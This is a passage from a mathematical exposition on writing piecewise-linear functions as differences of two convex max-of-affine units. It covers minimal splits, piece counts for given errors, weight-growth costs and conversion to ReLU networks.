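The nine combinations give seven different functions, namely 0, ±x, ±y and ±(x − y). The function 0 is unnecessary because it is halfway between x and −x and so is never larger than both. This leaves six pieces. In general, to test whether a piece a·x + b is necessary, we find the largest t for which some x satisfies a·x + b ≥ a′·x + b′ + t for every other piece a′·x + b′. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the largest t is zero or negative, the piece is unnecessary.

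The savings are greatest when there are few inputs and many units. With one input, the sum of a k-piece unit and an l-piece unit has at most k + l − 1 pieces, because it can bend only where one of the two bends. An example with two inputs is a 5 × 5 grid of points in the plane, each with a pyramid of four flat faces as in the previous section. The unit that adds up all 25 pyramids has 4²⁵ combinations of faces, about 10¹⁵, but only 100 pieces, because the pyramids bend only along the grid's diagonals, nine in each direction, which cut the plane into 100 cells.

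The number still grows quickly with the number of inputs. Tran and Wang prove that a sum of m units in general position (with weights that satisfy no special relations) has at least

(total number of pieces) − (m − 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d)

pieces, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m units. For two-piece units such as ReLU units, this is the exact number. Ten ReLU units with two inputs add up to one unit with 56 pieces, and with ten or more inputs they add up to one with 1,024.

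### Extending kinks to whole hyperplanes

A different construction prevents kinks from ending. Wherever g bends upwards, it equals the larger of two neighbouring affine functions, ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ, near the kink. The function max(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) has the same kink, but extends it along the whole hyperplane where ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ. Let h₁ be the sum of these two-piece functions, one for each hyperplane that contains an upward kink. If several upward kinks lie on the same hyperplane, h₁ includes only the function for the kink with the largest change in gradient. Then let h₂ = h₁ − g.

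The function h₂ = h₁ − g is convex because it is piecewise linear and never bends downwards at a kink. At an upward kink of g, h₁ bends upwards at least as much as g, so h₂ does not bend downwards. At a downward kink of g, −g bends upwards and h₁, being convex, does not bend downwards. Everywhere else g is affine, so any bend in h₂ comes from h₁.

For max(0, min(x₁, x₂)), the upward kinks lie on the two axes. The construction gives h₁ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁, x₂). This split is the larger of the two found above. Extending the upward kinks to full lines adds kinks along the negative halves of both axes, while the balanced split adds only one ray.

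h₁ has one piece for each cell into which the hyperplanes cut the space. Tran and Wang also measure the total size of the two-piece functions before they are multiplied out. By this measure, with two inputs, the extension makes h₁ at most three times as large as the smallest possible h₁.

### Two medians

The median of 0, x₁ and x₂ has three affine functions and six regions, one for each order of the three numbers. It is also the smallest of the three pairwise maxima:

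min(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₁, 0), max(x₂, 0)).

The max-min split therefore gives h₁ = max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). Let y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ y₃ be the numbers 0, x₁ and x₂ in decreasing order. Then h₁ = 2y₁ + y₂, because y₁ is the maximum of two pairs and y₂ of one. Subtracting the median y₂ leaves h₂ = 2y₁ = 2 max(0, x₁, x₂). Depending on the order, 2y₁ + y₂ is one of six affine functions and 2y₁ is one of three, so h₁ has six pieces and h₂ has three. The hyperplane extension gives the same two functions.

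A better split starts from the fact that the median is the sum of the two largest numbers minus the largest:

median(0, x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁, x₂).

At x = (3, 1), the difference between the two units is 4 − 3 = 1. Each unit has three pieces. In this example the upward kinks of the median are already balanced, so h₁ needs no other kinks.

The same idea works for any number of inputs. Brandenburg and colleagues write the k-th largest input as the sum of the k largest minus the sum of the k − 1 largest, and prove that this split is the unique minimal one. For the median of 11 inputs, h₁ is the maximum over all sums of six inputs and h₂ the maximum over all sums of five. There are 462 ways to choose six inputs out of eleven, and also 462 ways to choose five. The two general constructions fare much worse:

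| Split | Pieces of h₁ and h₂, median of 0, x₁, x₂ | Pieces of h₁ and h₂, median of 11 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane extension | 6 and 3 | 39,916,800 and 19,958,400 |
| Max-min form | 6 and 3 | 332,640 and 55,440 |
| Minimal split | 3 and 3 | 462 and 462 |

The counts for 11 inputs follow from the weights on the sorted inputs y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y₁₁. The hyperplane extension adds up the maxima of all 55 pairs, which gives h₁ = 10y₁ + 9y₂ + … + y₁₀. All the weights differ, so each of the 11! orders has its own affine function. Subtracting the median y₆ from h₁ gives y₆ and y₇ the same weight, so their order no longer matters and the number of affine functions halves. In the max-min form, h₁ adds up the maxima of all 462 groups of six inputs. This gives the six largest inputs the weights 252, 126, 56, 21, 6 and 1, and the other five a weight of 0, so only the order of the top six matters.

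The minimum number of affine pieces for h₁ is 462. The median bends upwards wherever the sixth and seventh largest inputs change places, and h₁ must bend there too. These kinks divide the input space into 462 zones, one for each possible set of the six largest inputs. No affine piece of h₁ can cross a boundary between zones, so each zone needs at least one piece of its own. The same argument applies to h₂, using the fifth and sixth largest inputs.

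The median of 11 inputs uses only 11 affine functions, so a two-unit network may need many more pieces than the function has affine functions. The median has 2,772 regions, since any of the 11 inputs can be the median and any five of the other ten can lie above it. Ploussard, Li and Pavičević (2025) note in *Tightening the mixed integer linear formulation for the piecewise linear approximation* that every region of g is the intersection of a region of h₁ with a region of h₂. The number of regions N is therefore at most the product of the two units' piece counts, and a function with many regions can split into two units with few pieces. *When MILP Beats QP* (2026) approximates the product x₁x₂ on the unit square by a function with 2n(n + 1) regions that splits into two units of 2n pieces each. For n = 10, that is 220 regions from two units with 20 pieces each.

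### What is known about minimal splits

Tran and Wang call a split minimal if no other split has fewer pieces in one unit without having more in the other. Their main positive result beyond one input covers functions of two inputs whose regions are wedges that all meet at one point, such as max(0, min(x₁, x₂)) and the median of 0, x₁ and x₂. They construct a split by collecting the function's upward kinks and, if these do not balance, adding the single ray that balances them. They prove that this split is minimal. The result depends on measuring size by the number of pieces. *Minimum volumes of tropical rational functions* (2024) shows that a function of two inputs can have several smallest splits when size is measured by a certain volume instead.

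For three or more inputs, Tran and Wang suggested building h₁ from two-dimensional solutions. In three dimensions, several regions of g can meet along a ray. Around each ray, the problem is two-dimensional, and the gradients of the pieces of h₁ there form the corners of a polygon. They proposed solving the problem around each ray separately and then gluing the polygons together along their shared edges.

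Brandenburg and colleagues found a function for which the polygons do not fit together. It is the maximum of 0 and the six functions min(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ) with i ≠ j in {1, 2, 3}. Four of its polygons, around the rays through (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), cannot share all the required edges, wherever one places them. The general constructions still split this function, but the proposed method does not.

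In their own approach, Brandenburg and colleagues fix in advance where the two units may have kinks. Each unit then corresponds to a list of numbers, one for each permitted kink, giving how strongly it bends there. The numbers cannot be negative because the units are convex, they must balance wherever kinks meet, and the numbers for h₁ minus those for h₂ must equal the numbers for g. These conditions are all linear, so the possible splits form a polyhedron (a region with flat sides), which they call the decomposition polyhedron.

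For max(0, min(x₁, x₂)), suppose the units may have kinks along the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂. The polyhedron then has two corners, which are the two splits found above, one with four and three pieces and the other with three and two. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that every minimal split among the permitted ones is a corner, so the minimal splits can be found in finitely many steps by listing the corners and comparing them. A linear program that minimises the total bending of h₁ also finds a split from which no common convex part can be removed. In the example, the total bending is 2 + √2, or about 3.41, for the smaller split and 4 for the larger, so the program returns the smaller one.

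The result depends on which kinks are permitted. If the line x₁ = x₂ is available only in the positive quadrant, where g itself has a kink, the balancing ray towards (−1, −1) is missing, so the smaller split is excluded. Brandenburg and colleagues use a similar function to show that the kinks produced by the hyperplane extension can exclude the best split. They know of no finite procedure that finds a minimal split for every function without fixing the kinks first.

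Brandenburg and colleagues prove that if g is a weighted sum of ReLU units that bend along different hyperplanes, then collecting the positive terms in h₁ and the negative terms in h₂ gives the unique minimal split. Merging the ReLU units into two units this way can produce exponentially many pieces, and no other split of the same function avoids this.

It is also unclear how many pieces the two units need in the worst case. Brandenburg and colleagues list as an open problem whether every function with N regions in d dimensions has a split in which the number of pieces in each unit is at most polynomial in d and N. This affects the 2013 paper, where Goodfellow and colleagues use k both for the number of regions of g and for the number of pieces in each unit. With one input, k pieces are enough for k regions, because at most k − 1 kinks go into either unit. With more inputs, a proof that k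 pieces are enough would settle the open problem. If k instead meant the number of different affine functions, the median of 11 inputs would be a counterexample to the claim that k pieces are enough. The universal approximation theorem is unaffected, since it allows k to be as large as necessary, but the number of regions of an interpolant is not a safe estimate of the number of pieces its two units will need.

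### The cost in weights

A split can also make the weights much larger than the slopes of g. For example, g could be a zigzag on [0, 1] with M equal teeth, each rising from 0 with slope 1 and falling back to 0 with slope −1. In each of the M − 1 valleys between the teeth, the slope of g rises by 2, so the slope of h₁ rises by at least 2. The slopes of h₁ therefore span a range of at least 2(M − 1). With 100 teeth the range is at least 198, although g is never steeper than 1.

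The values of h₁ also grow with the number of teeth, M. For even M, the kinks in the valleys contribute M/2 to h₁(0) + h₁(1) − 2h₁(1/2). Adding another convex function can only increase this quantity, and adding an affine function does not change it. So h₁ is at least M/4 higher at one of the two ends than in the middle. With 100 teeth, h₁ varies by at least 25, while g never exceeds 0.005. The network computes g as a small difference between two large numbers, so rounding errors matter. Even if the values of h₁ are centred on zero, some reach 12.5 in size. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008, which is more than the height of a tooth.

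No choice of split avoids this, since the argument applies to every h₁. The max-min split can make it worse. *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (2026) applies the same identity to a minimum of N convex functions with Lipschitz constant L, and bounds the Lipschitz constants of the two parts by LN and L(N − 1). The slopes of the units can thus grow in proportion to N, even where g does not require steep units.

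### Functions with no exact split

Every piecewise-linear function is a difference of two convex functions, and so are many smooth functions. If f has continuous second derivatives on a closed box, then f(x) + c‖x‖² is convex for a large enough c, and subtracting c‖x‖² gives f back. For sin(πx), c = π²/2 is enough. A max-of-affine unit can approximate each of the two convex functions by taking the maximum of its tangent planes, which gives another way to build a two-unit network.

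In 1959, Philip Hartman proved that a function on an open convex set is a difference of convex functions if it can be written as one near every point. Not every continuous function is such a difference. With one input, the slope of a convex function is finite at every interior point of its domain and never decreases, so the slope of a difference h₁ − h₂ can rise and fall by only a finite total amount on any closed interval inside the domain. The function x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, is not such a difference, even though it has a Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1]. Near 0 its slope swings between about −1 and 1 infinitely often, and each upward swing would have to raise the slope of h₁ by about 2.

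The function √|x| on [−1, 1] fails more simply, because it becomes infinitely steep at 0. It has no exact split, but the theorem still provides two-unit networks within any ε > 0 of it. Their weights must grow as ε shrinks. Suppose h₁ − h₂ stays within ε of √|x|, and compare the values at −t, 0 and t. The network is at most ε at 0 and at least √t − ε at the other two points. Since h₂ is convex, this gives

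h₁(t) + h₁(−t) − 2h₁(0) ≥ 2(√t − 2ε).

The left side is at most t times the range of slopes of h₁ between −t and t. For ε up to 1/4, choosing t = 16ε² shows that this range is at least 1/(4ε). An error of 0.001 requires slopes that differ by at least 250, however many pieces the units have.

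## How many pieces a given error requires

The theorem guarantees that some k is large enough for every ε, but does not say how large. For sin(πx) on [−1, 1], interpolating between equally spaced points and splitting the result gives these figures:

| Marked points | Pieces per unit | Adjustable numbers | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 4 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 12 | 48 | just under 0.01 |
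| 225 | 112 | 448 | just under 0.0001 |

With n equal segments (n even), the interpolant has n/2 − 1 upward kinks to the left of 0 and as many downward kinks to the right, so each unit has n/2 pieces. The error is at most π²/(2n²). Dividing the error by 100 therefore takes about ten times as many pieces.

Better-placed kinks reduce these numbers, but only by a constant factor. Suppose that the second derivative of f is at least m on an interval of length L, and that an affine function stays within ε of f there. The sum of the values of f at the two ends, minus twice its value in the middle, is at least mL²/4. For an affine function the same combination is zero, and errors of at most ε can change it by at most 4ε. So mL²/4 ≤ 4ε, or L ≤ 4√(ε/m). Applying this bound to many short intervals shows that sin(πx) takes about 1.2/√ε segments when ε is small, which is 120 segments for an error of 0.0001.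 With one input and k pieces per unit, a two-unit network has at most 2k − 1 segments, so it needs about 60 pieces per unit. Spacing the kinks according to the curvature and letting the lines overshoot the curve slightly achieves this count.

### Only piecewise-linear functions need a bounded number of pieces

If f is piecewise-linear, two units can represent it exactly, so one value of k works for every ε. No other continuous function on a box has this property. Suppose a fixed k works for every ε, and take a sequence of two-unit networks with k pieces per unit whose errors shrink to zero.

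1. **Each network has few regions.** They are convex, and as noted earlier there are at most k² of them, one for each pair of pieces.
2. **The regions settle down.** By Blaschke's selection theorem, any sequence of convex sets inside a box has a subsequence that converges to a convex set. We can therefore pick a subsequence of networks along which every region converges. The limiting regions still cover the box.
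3. **f is affine on each limiting region.** Well inside a limiting region, the networks are eventually affine, and a limit of affine functions is affine. Limiting regions without any interior do not matter, because the others already cover the box.

So f is affine on each of at most k² convex regions. The weights may grow without limit along the sequence, but the argument does not involve them.

For a smooth function, the bound on L also gives a minimum rate at which k must grow as ε shrinks. If f has continuous second derivatives and is not affine, then f curves along some line segment in the box. The network has at most 2k − 1 affine stretches on that segment, so k must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε. With several inputs, k usually has to grow much faster.

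### The function ‖x‖²

For ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d², we can work out the number of regions almost exactly. Let ℓ be an affine function that stays within ε of ‖x‖² on a convex region R. Completing the square gives

‖x‖² − ℓ(x) = ‖x − c‖² + b

for some point c and some number b. The left side lies between −ε and ε, so ‖x − c‖² varies by at most 2ε over R. Let p be the point of R, or of its boundary, that is closest to c. Since R is convex, the directions from p to c and from p to any other point x of R form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so ‖x − c‖² ≥ ‖p − c‖² + ‖x − p‖². Hence ‖x − p‖² ≤ 2ε, and R fits in a ball of radius √(2ε) around p.

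Let v_d be the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. Each region has a volume of at most v_d(2ε)^(d/2), so covering the unit cube takes at least

N ≥ 1 / (v_d (2ε)^(d/2))

regions. The argument never uses continuity, so the bound also holds for approximations that jump between regions.

In the other direction, suppose that balls of radius √(2ε) around points p₁, …, p_N cover the domain. Take the tangent plane to ‖x‖² at each p_i and raise it by ε. The maximum of these planes is a single max-of-affine unit with N pieces. It differs from ‖x‖² by r² − ε, where r is the distance from x to the nearest p_i, and this number lies between −ε and ε. The smallest possible number of regions is therefore exactly the smallest number of balls of radius √(2ε) that cover the domain. On the unit cube, placing the balls at the centres of a grid of small cubes gives an upper bound. For ε = 0.01 the two bounds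 are:

| Inputs d | Regions needed, at least | Pieces with a cubic grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 85 | 343 |
| 5 | 3,359 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The gap for ten inputs exists because a cubic grid covers space inefficiently in high dimensions and because balls overlap when they cover a cube. Both columns grow in proportion to ε^(−d/2), so dividing the error by 100 multiplies the number of pieces by 10^d.

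These figures depend heavily on requiring a small error everywhere. For example, the average squared pixel intensity of a 28 × 28 image is ‖x‖²/784 on the unit cube with 784 inputs, and its values lie between 0 and 1. By the volume bound, approximating it to within 0.01 everywhere takes more than 10¹⁸⁴ regions. But if the pixels are independent and uniformly distributed, a single affine function, the average intensity minus 1/6, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.0027. Nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁴ regions cover images that almost never occur under that distribution.

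### Upper bounds for other functions

Tangent planes can be used to approximate every smooth convex function. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, consider convex functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most M. They choose points so that every input is within distance r of one, and take the maximum of the tangent planes at those points. The plane at the nearest point falls short of the function by at most Mr²/2. Covering a bounded domain takes a number of points proportional to r^(−d), so the error with k pieces is of order k^(−2/d), the same rate as for ‖x‖².

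The gradient converges more slowly than the values. Park and Kim show that the average error in the gradient is of order k^(−1/d), and that no better rate is possible for one unit over this class of functions. Their example is again a multiple of ‖x‖², whose gradient is different at every point, while the gradient of a unit with k pieces takes at most k values. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many pieces for the values and 1,024 times as many for the gradient. A network can therefore approximate a function closely and still approximate its derivatives poorly.

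A smooth function f that is not convex needs both units. The previous section added a multiple of ‖x‖² to write f as a difference of two convex functions, then approximated each with tangent planes. If the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most M, adding (M/2)‖x‖² is enough. With tangent planes at the same k points in both units, the error is at most Mr², again of order k^(−2/d). Park and Kim use the same split for a class of non-convex functions, but their network subtracts the exact quadratic, which a max-of-affine unit can only approximate.

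The literature is less clear about convex functions with corners. Kur and Putterman (2022), in *Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimators For Multivariate Convex Regression*, study convex functions of d ≥ 5 inputs that are Lipschitz but not necessarily smooth. They prove that piecewise-affine functions with k simplices as regions can approximate these with a root-mean-square error of order k^(−2/d), up to logarithmic factors. For the uniform error, they cite the slower rate k^(−1/d).

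That rate is too pessimistic for max-of-affine units, as the case of one input shows. Let f be convex on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant λ. Its slope rises by at most 2λ in total, so we can cut the interval into k parts, each of length at most 2/k, such that the slope rises by at most 4λ/k inside each part. Joining the points of the graph at the ends of the parts with line segments gives a convex function with k pieces. A chord over a part of length L on which the slope rises by s lies at most Ls/4 above the function. The error is therefore at most 2λ/k², even if f has corners. A 1974 theorem of Dudley's on approximating convex bodies by polytopes gives the corresponding rate, k^(−2/d), for any number d of inputs.

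Without convexity or smoothness, the error shrinks more slowly as k grows. The paraboloid formula for two units has one piece per chosen point and an error of at most λδ, where δ is the largest distance from an input to the nearest chosen point. This gives an error of order k^(−1/d). With one input, a zigzag shows that a faster rate is impossible in general. Let f rise and fall M times on [0, 1] with slopes λ and −λ, so that its teeth have height λ/(2M). An approximation with an error below λ/(4M) must cross the level λ/(4M) at least 2M times. As with sin(2πmx) earlier, a network with at most 2k − 1 segments can do this only if k is larger than M. For a zigzag with slopes ±1 and an error of 0.001, each unit needs roughly 250 pieces.

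### Two units with k pieces can have k² regions

Because the regions of two units overlap, turning a lower bound on the number of regions N into a lower bound on k requires knowing how many regions the units can create together. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2022), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, determine the largest number of regions that one layer of max-of-affine units can create. For two units with k pieces each, it is 2k − 1 with one input and k² with two or more. Two units reach k² if, for example, h₁ depends only on x₁ and h₂ only on x₂, since their kinks then form a k × k grid of rectangles.

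Counting regions therefore proves only that k ≥ √N. For some functions the square root is real. The product of two inputs is

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range over an interval of length 2. If each unit approximates its squared term with five equal segments, its error is at most 0.005, so the total error is at most 0.01. Together, the two units divide the square into 21 regions.

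The function ‖x‖² allows no such saving, even though it differs from the product only in the sign of one curvature. To see this, let h₁ − h₂ stay within ε of ‖x‖², and look at a region S on which h₁ equals one affine function ℓ. On S, the convex function h₂ must stay within ε of ℓ(x) − ‖x‖², which is concave. Compare the values at two points x and y of S with the value at their midpoint. At the midpoint, ℓ(x) − ‖x‖² exceeds the average of its two end values by ‖x − y‖²/4, while h₂ does not exceed the average of its own. Errors of at most ε can make up a difference of at most 2ε, so

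‖x − y‖² ≤ 8ε.

Every region of h₁ therefore has a diameter of at most 2√(2ε). The ball has the largest volume of any set with a given diameter, so each region has a volume of at most v_d(2ε)^(d/2). This is the same limit as before, but it now applies to the pieces of h₁ alone, so the second unit does not reduce the number h₁ needs. For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, that number is at least 1.2 × 10⁸, whereas the bound k ≥ √N gives only about 11,000.

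The same argument covers every quadratic function. Suppose f curves upwards in p independent directions and downwards in q others. Restricting f to the upward directions shows that h₁ needs on the order of ε^(−p/2) pieces, and restricting it to the downward directions shows that h₂ needs on the order of ε^(−q/2). These orders are also enough, since each unit can approximate its own part of f. The full square-root saving appears only when p and q are equal, and there is no saving when all the curvature has one sign.

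### A bound from the number of weights

For functions that are neither quadratic nor convex, another argument bounds k from below by comparing the number of sign patterns that two-unit networks can produce with the number that a class of target functions requires, instead of counting regions. The pseudo-dimension of a family of functions measures the first number. It is the largest m for which one can choose m points and a threshold at each so that, however the points are labelled "above" or "below", some function in the family exceeds the threshold at exactly the points labelled "above". The family must produce all 2^m labellings, so a large pseudo-dimension requires a very flexible family.

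The pseudo-dimension of two-unit networks with k pieces per unit is at most of order dk log k, for the following reason.

1. **Fix the points and let the weights vary.** A network has W = 2k(d + 1) weights and constants. At a fixed point, the value of each affine piece is a linear function of these W numbers.
2. **List the comparisons that decide the label.** At each point, k(k − 1) comparisons between pieces of the same unit settle which pieces attain the two maxima. Another k² comparisons settle whether a piece of h₁ minus a piece of h₂ exceeds the threshold. That makes fewer than 2k² comparisons per point.
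3. **Count the cells.** Each comparison corresponds to a hyperplane in the W-dimensional space of weights. All m points together give fewer than 2mk² hyperplanes, which cut the space into at most (2emk²/W)^W cells if m is at least W, where e ≈ 2.718. Within one cell the labels do not change.
4. **Compare with the number of labellings.** All 2^m labellings must occur, so m ≤ W log₂(2emk²/W). Solving this for m gives the order dk log k.

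Balázs obtains a bound of the same form for a related family, maxima of K terms with bounded weights. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of that family is of order dK, times a logarithmic factor.

The second half of the argument builds target functions that require many patterns. Cut the unit cube into n^d small cubes. Inside each one, place a bump of radius r = 1/(2n) around the centre c:

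± (r²/4) (1 − ‖x − c‖²/r²)².

Each bump is zero outside the ball of radius r and has height 1/(16n²). Its gradient changes at a rate of at most 2, the rate for ‖x‖². The sign of each bump can be chosen freely, so there are 2^(n^d) such functions. If ε is smaller than the height of the bumps, an approximation within ε must have the correct sign at every centre. If k pieces per unit were enough for all of these functions, two-unit networks of this size could produce every labelling of the n^d centres with threshold zero, and their pseudo-dimension would be at least n^d.

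Choosing n just below 1/(4√ε) shows that dk log k must be at least of order (16ε)^(−d/2). Some function in this smooth class therefore needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces, up to a logarithm, which matches the upper bound from tangent planes. The same argument with cones of slope λ instead of smooth bumps shows that dk log k must be at least of order (λ/(2ε))^d for the worst Lipschitz function, which matches the paraboloid formula up to a logarithm.

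In practice the constants are weak. For two inputs and ε = 0.0001, the bump argument proves that some function needs at least 8 pieces per unit, while the argument for ‖x‖² proves that ‖x‖² needs at least 1,592. Counting weights is more general, though, because it doesn't require convexity and applies to other arrangements of units with little change. The pseudo-dimension is also relevant to how much data a fit requires.

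### Minimum counts for functions of two inputs

The rates give how fast the number of pieces grows, but not how many pieces a given function needs at a given error. That number matters in optimisation, where engineers replace nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear ones and every extra piece slows the solver. Until recently, they had several heuristics for two-input functions but no general way to tell how far the results were from the minimum. *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026) gives the first lower bounds for the standard benchmark of nine functions, each at five error levels.

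Their method reduces the problem to colouring points. It starts with 100 points spread over the domain. For each pair, it checks whether any affine function can stay within the permitted error at sampled points on the segment between them. If none can, the two points cannot belong to the same piece, because a piece is convex and would contain the whole segment. A small linear program runs a similar test on groups of three or more points. If each point takes the colour of its piece, any valid approximation gives a colouring in which no incompatible group is all one colour. The smallest number of colours that allows this is therefore a lower bound on the number of pieces, and a finer set of points can raise it.

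Duguet and colleagues compare four versions of this bound. The strongest also requires an affine function for each colour and forbids overlaps between the areas that the colours occupy. The weakest only involves finding a large set of points that are all incompatible with one another. With an hour of computing time per case, the strongest version gave the best bound in 37 of the 45 cases. In the other eight, the permitted error was small, and the strongest version needed too much computation to solve well.

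In 16 of the 45 cases, the lower bound matched the number of pieces in the best known approximation, so the minimum is known. It is at most six pieces in all 16 cases and more than one in 13 of them. In seven other cases the bounds differ by one piece. The relative gap is widest for the product xy on [2, 8] × [2, 4] with an error of 0.05, where the minimum lies between 13 and 49 pieces.

The study allows approximations whose pieces do not join continuously. Its lower bounds on the number of pieces also apply to continuous approximations, which are a special case. But a two-unit network is always continuous, so the number of pieces it needs may exceed the study's upper bounds.

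For two of the benchmark functions, the constructions in this section do better than the study's heuristics and have no jumps. The first is x² + y² on a 7 × 3 rectangle. Its minimum is exactly the number of discs of radius √(2ε) that cover the rectangle, and staggered rows of discs cover it economically:

| Permitted error | Bounds of Duguet and colleagues | Pieces from staggered discs |
|---|---|---|
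| 0.5 | 10 to 12 | 11 (rows of 5 and 6) |
| 0.25 | 18 to 21 | 19 (rows of 6, 7 and 6) |
| 0.1 | 35 to 55 | 47 (rows of 9, 10, 9, 10 and 9) |

The lower bound for an error of 0.1 also improves to 41. Each region is a convex polygon inside a disc of radius √0.2. When convex polygons tile a rectangle, they have at most six corners on average, because the corners that meet at any point have an average angle of at most 120 degrees. A polygon with s corners inside a disc of radius r has area at most (s/2)r² sin(2π/s). This expression rises with s at a decreasing rate, so the average area is at most that of a regular hexagon inscribed in the disc, about 2.598r². Dividing the rectangle's area of 21 by 2.598 × 0.2 gives 40.4, so at least 41 pieces are necessary. The minimum is between 41 and 47.

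The second function is the product xy. After rescaling the two inputs so that the rectangle [2, 8] × [2, 4] becomes a square, we can write the product as a difference of two squared terms and approximate each term with eight equal linear segments. The error is 3/64, or about 0.047, which is within the permitted 0.05. The two units, with eight pieces each, create 40 regions, nine fewer than the best approximation in the study.

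## Using more units or more layers instead

Allowing only two units can greatly increase the number of pieces needed. To approximate ‖x‖² within 0.01 on the unit cube with ten inputs, a single unit needs at least 1.2 × 10⁸ pieces by the volume bound in the previous section, and adding a second unit does not lower that number. Ten units can reach the same accuracy with 120 pieces in total.

‖x‖² is a sum of ten squares, so each coordinate can have its own unit. Each unit takes the maximum of twelve tangents to x², one at the midpoint of each of twelve equal intervals of [0, 1]. This maximum falls below x² by at most (1/24)² = 1/576, so raising every tangent by half that amount keeps the error within 1/1152 in either direction. The sum of the ten units is therefore off by at most 10/1152, or about 0.0087. Since each unit depends on only one coordinate, the network has 240 adjustable numbers.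 A single unit would need at least 1.3 × 10⁹.

Multiplying out the sum of the ten units gives one unit with 12¹⁰ pieces, or about 6.2 × 10¹⁰. This is the cubic-grid unit of the previous section apart from a small constant, so both networks compute essentially the same function, with the same number of regions. The ten-unit network is smaller because it stores the twelve slopes for each coordinate once, while the single unit stores every combination of them.

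The saving depends on the target being a sum of functions of one coordinate. The weight-counting argument from the previous section also applies to a single layer with any number of max-of-affine units of any size. With W adjustable numbers, such a layer can produce every labelling of at most about W log W points. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 on the worst smooth function of ten inputs therefore takes about 10¹⁰ times as many adjustable numbers, however one divides the pieces among the units.

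### Units with d + 1 pieces

Every piecewise-linear function can be written as a sum of small units. Shuning Wang, whose 2004 paper supplies the convex split in the proof of the two-unit theorem, proved this with Xusheng Sun in 2005. For every piecewise-linear function f of d inputs, there are finitely many max-of-affine units u₁, …, u_R, each with at most d + 1 pieces, such that

f = ±u₁ ± u₂ ± … ± u_R

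for some choice of signs. The theorem limits the size of each unit but not their number R.

With one input, the theorem says that two pieces per unit are enough. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ have increasing slopes and each is the largest somewhere, then

max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃) = max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) + max(ℓ₂, ℓ₃) − ℓ₂.

The general case has a geometric proof. If the affine functions have no constants, the slopes of each piece give a point in d-dimensional space, and the unit's output depends only on the convex hull of these points. The hull can be cut into simplices, which have d + 1 corners each. The unit for the whole hull equals the sum of the units for the simplices, with corrections for the faces they share, which have fewer corners. If the pieces have constants, the constants determine how to cut the hull.

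For example, the four slopes of max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) are the corners of a square. Cutting the square along a diagonal gives

max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) = max(0, x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) − max(x₁, x₂).

The three small units have eight pieces in total, compared with four in the original. In general, a two-input unit whose slopes are the k corners of a polygon becomes 2k − 5 units with 5k − 12 pieces in total. Using small units therefore does not in itself reduce the number of pieces. It does so when f is a sum for which a single unit would need a piece for every combination of the terms' pieces, as with the ten squares.

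As with sums of ReLU units, we can turn Wang and Sun's sum into a two-unit network by merging its positive terms into one unit and its negative terms into the other, though the resulting network may have exponentially more pieces.

### Converting to ReLU units

Most networks in practice use ReLU units, so it is useful to know what a max-of-affine unit costs in that form. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, by Rueß and colleagues (2026), starts from the identity

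max(u, v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) + ReLU(u − v).

The first two terms only pass v through the layer, and the third adds the amount by which u exceeds v, if any. The maximum of two affine functions therefore takes three ReLU units in one hidden layer.

A ReLU network can find the maximum of k pieces like a knockout tournament. The first hidden layer compares the pieces in pairs, the second compares the winners, and so on. This takes k − 1 comparisons in ⌈log₂ k⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is a power of two, a two-unit network becomes a ReLU network with 6(k − 1) units, which is 42 units in three layers for k = 8. If a round has an odd number of entries, one value passes through without a comparison, which takes two extra ReLU units.

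The tournament uses more ReLU units than necessary for functions of one input, where each kink needs only one. The ten 12-piece units for ‖x‖² have 110 kinks in total, so they can be converted to 111 ReLU units in a single hidden layer, one for each kink and one for the remaining affine part. Using the tournament to convert a single max-of-affine unit that approximates ‖x‖² equally well would take 27 layers and more than 3.6 × 10⁸ ReLU units.

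If we first apply Wang and Sun's theorem, the number of layers no longer depends on k. Each small unit has at most d + 1 pieces, so ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for every piecewise-linear function of d inputs. That is four layers for ten inputs and ten layers for the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image.

### Two hidden layers are enough

For several years, researchers suspected that the tournament used as few layers as possible. One hidden layer can't compute even the maximum of three numbers exactly. A ReLU unit bends along a whole hyperplane, so a weighted sum of ReLU units bends only along whole hyperplanes, each by a constant amount. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) instead bends along three rays that end at the origin. In 2021, Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the maximum of n numbers requires at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers.

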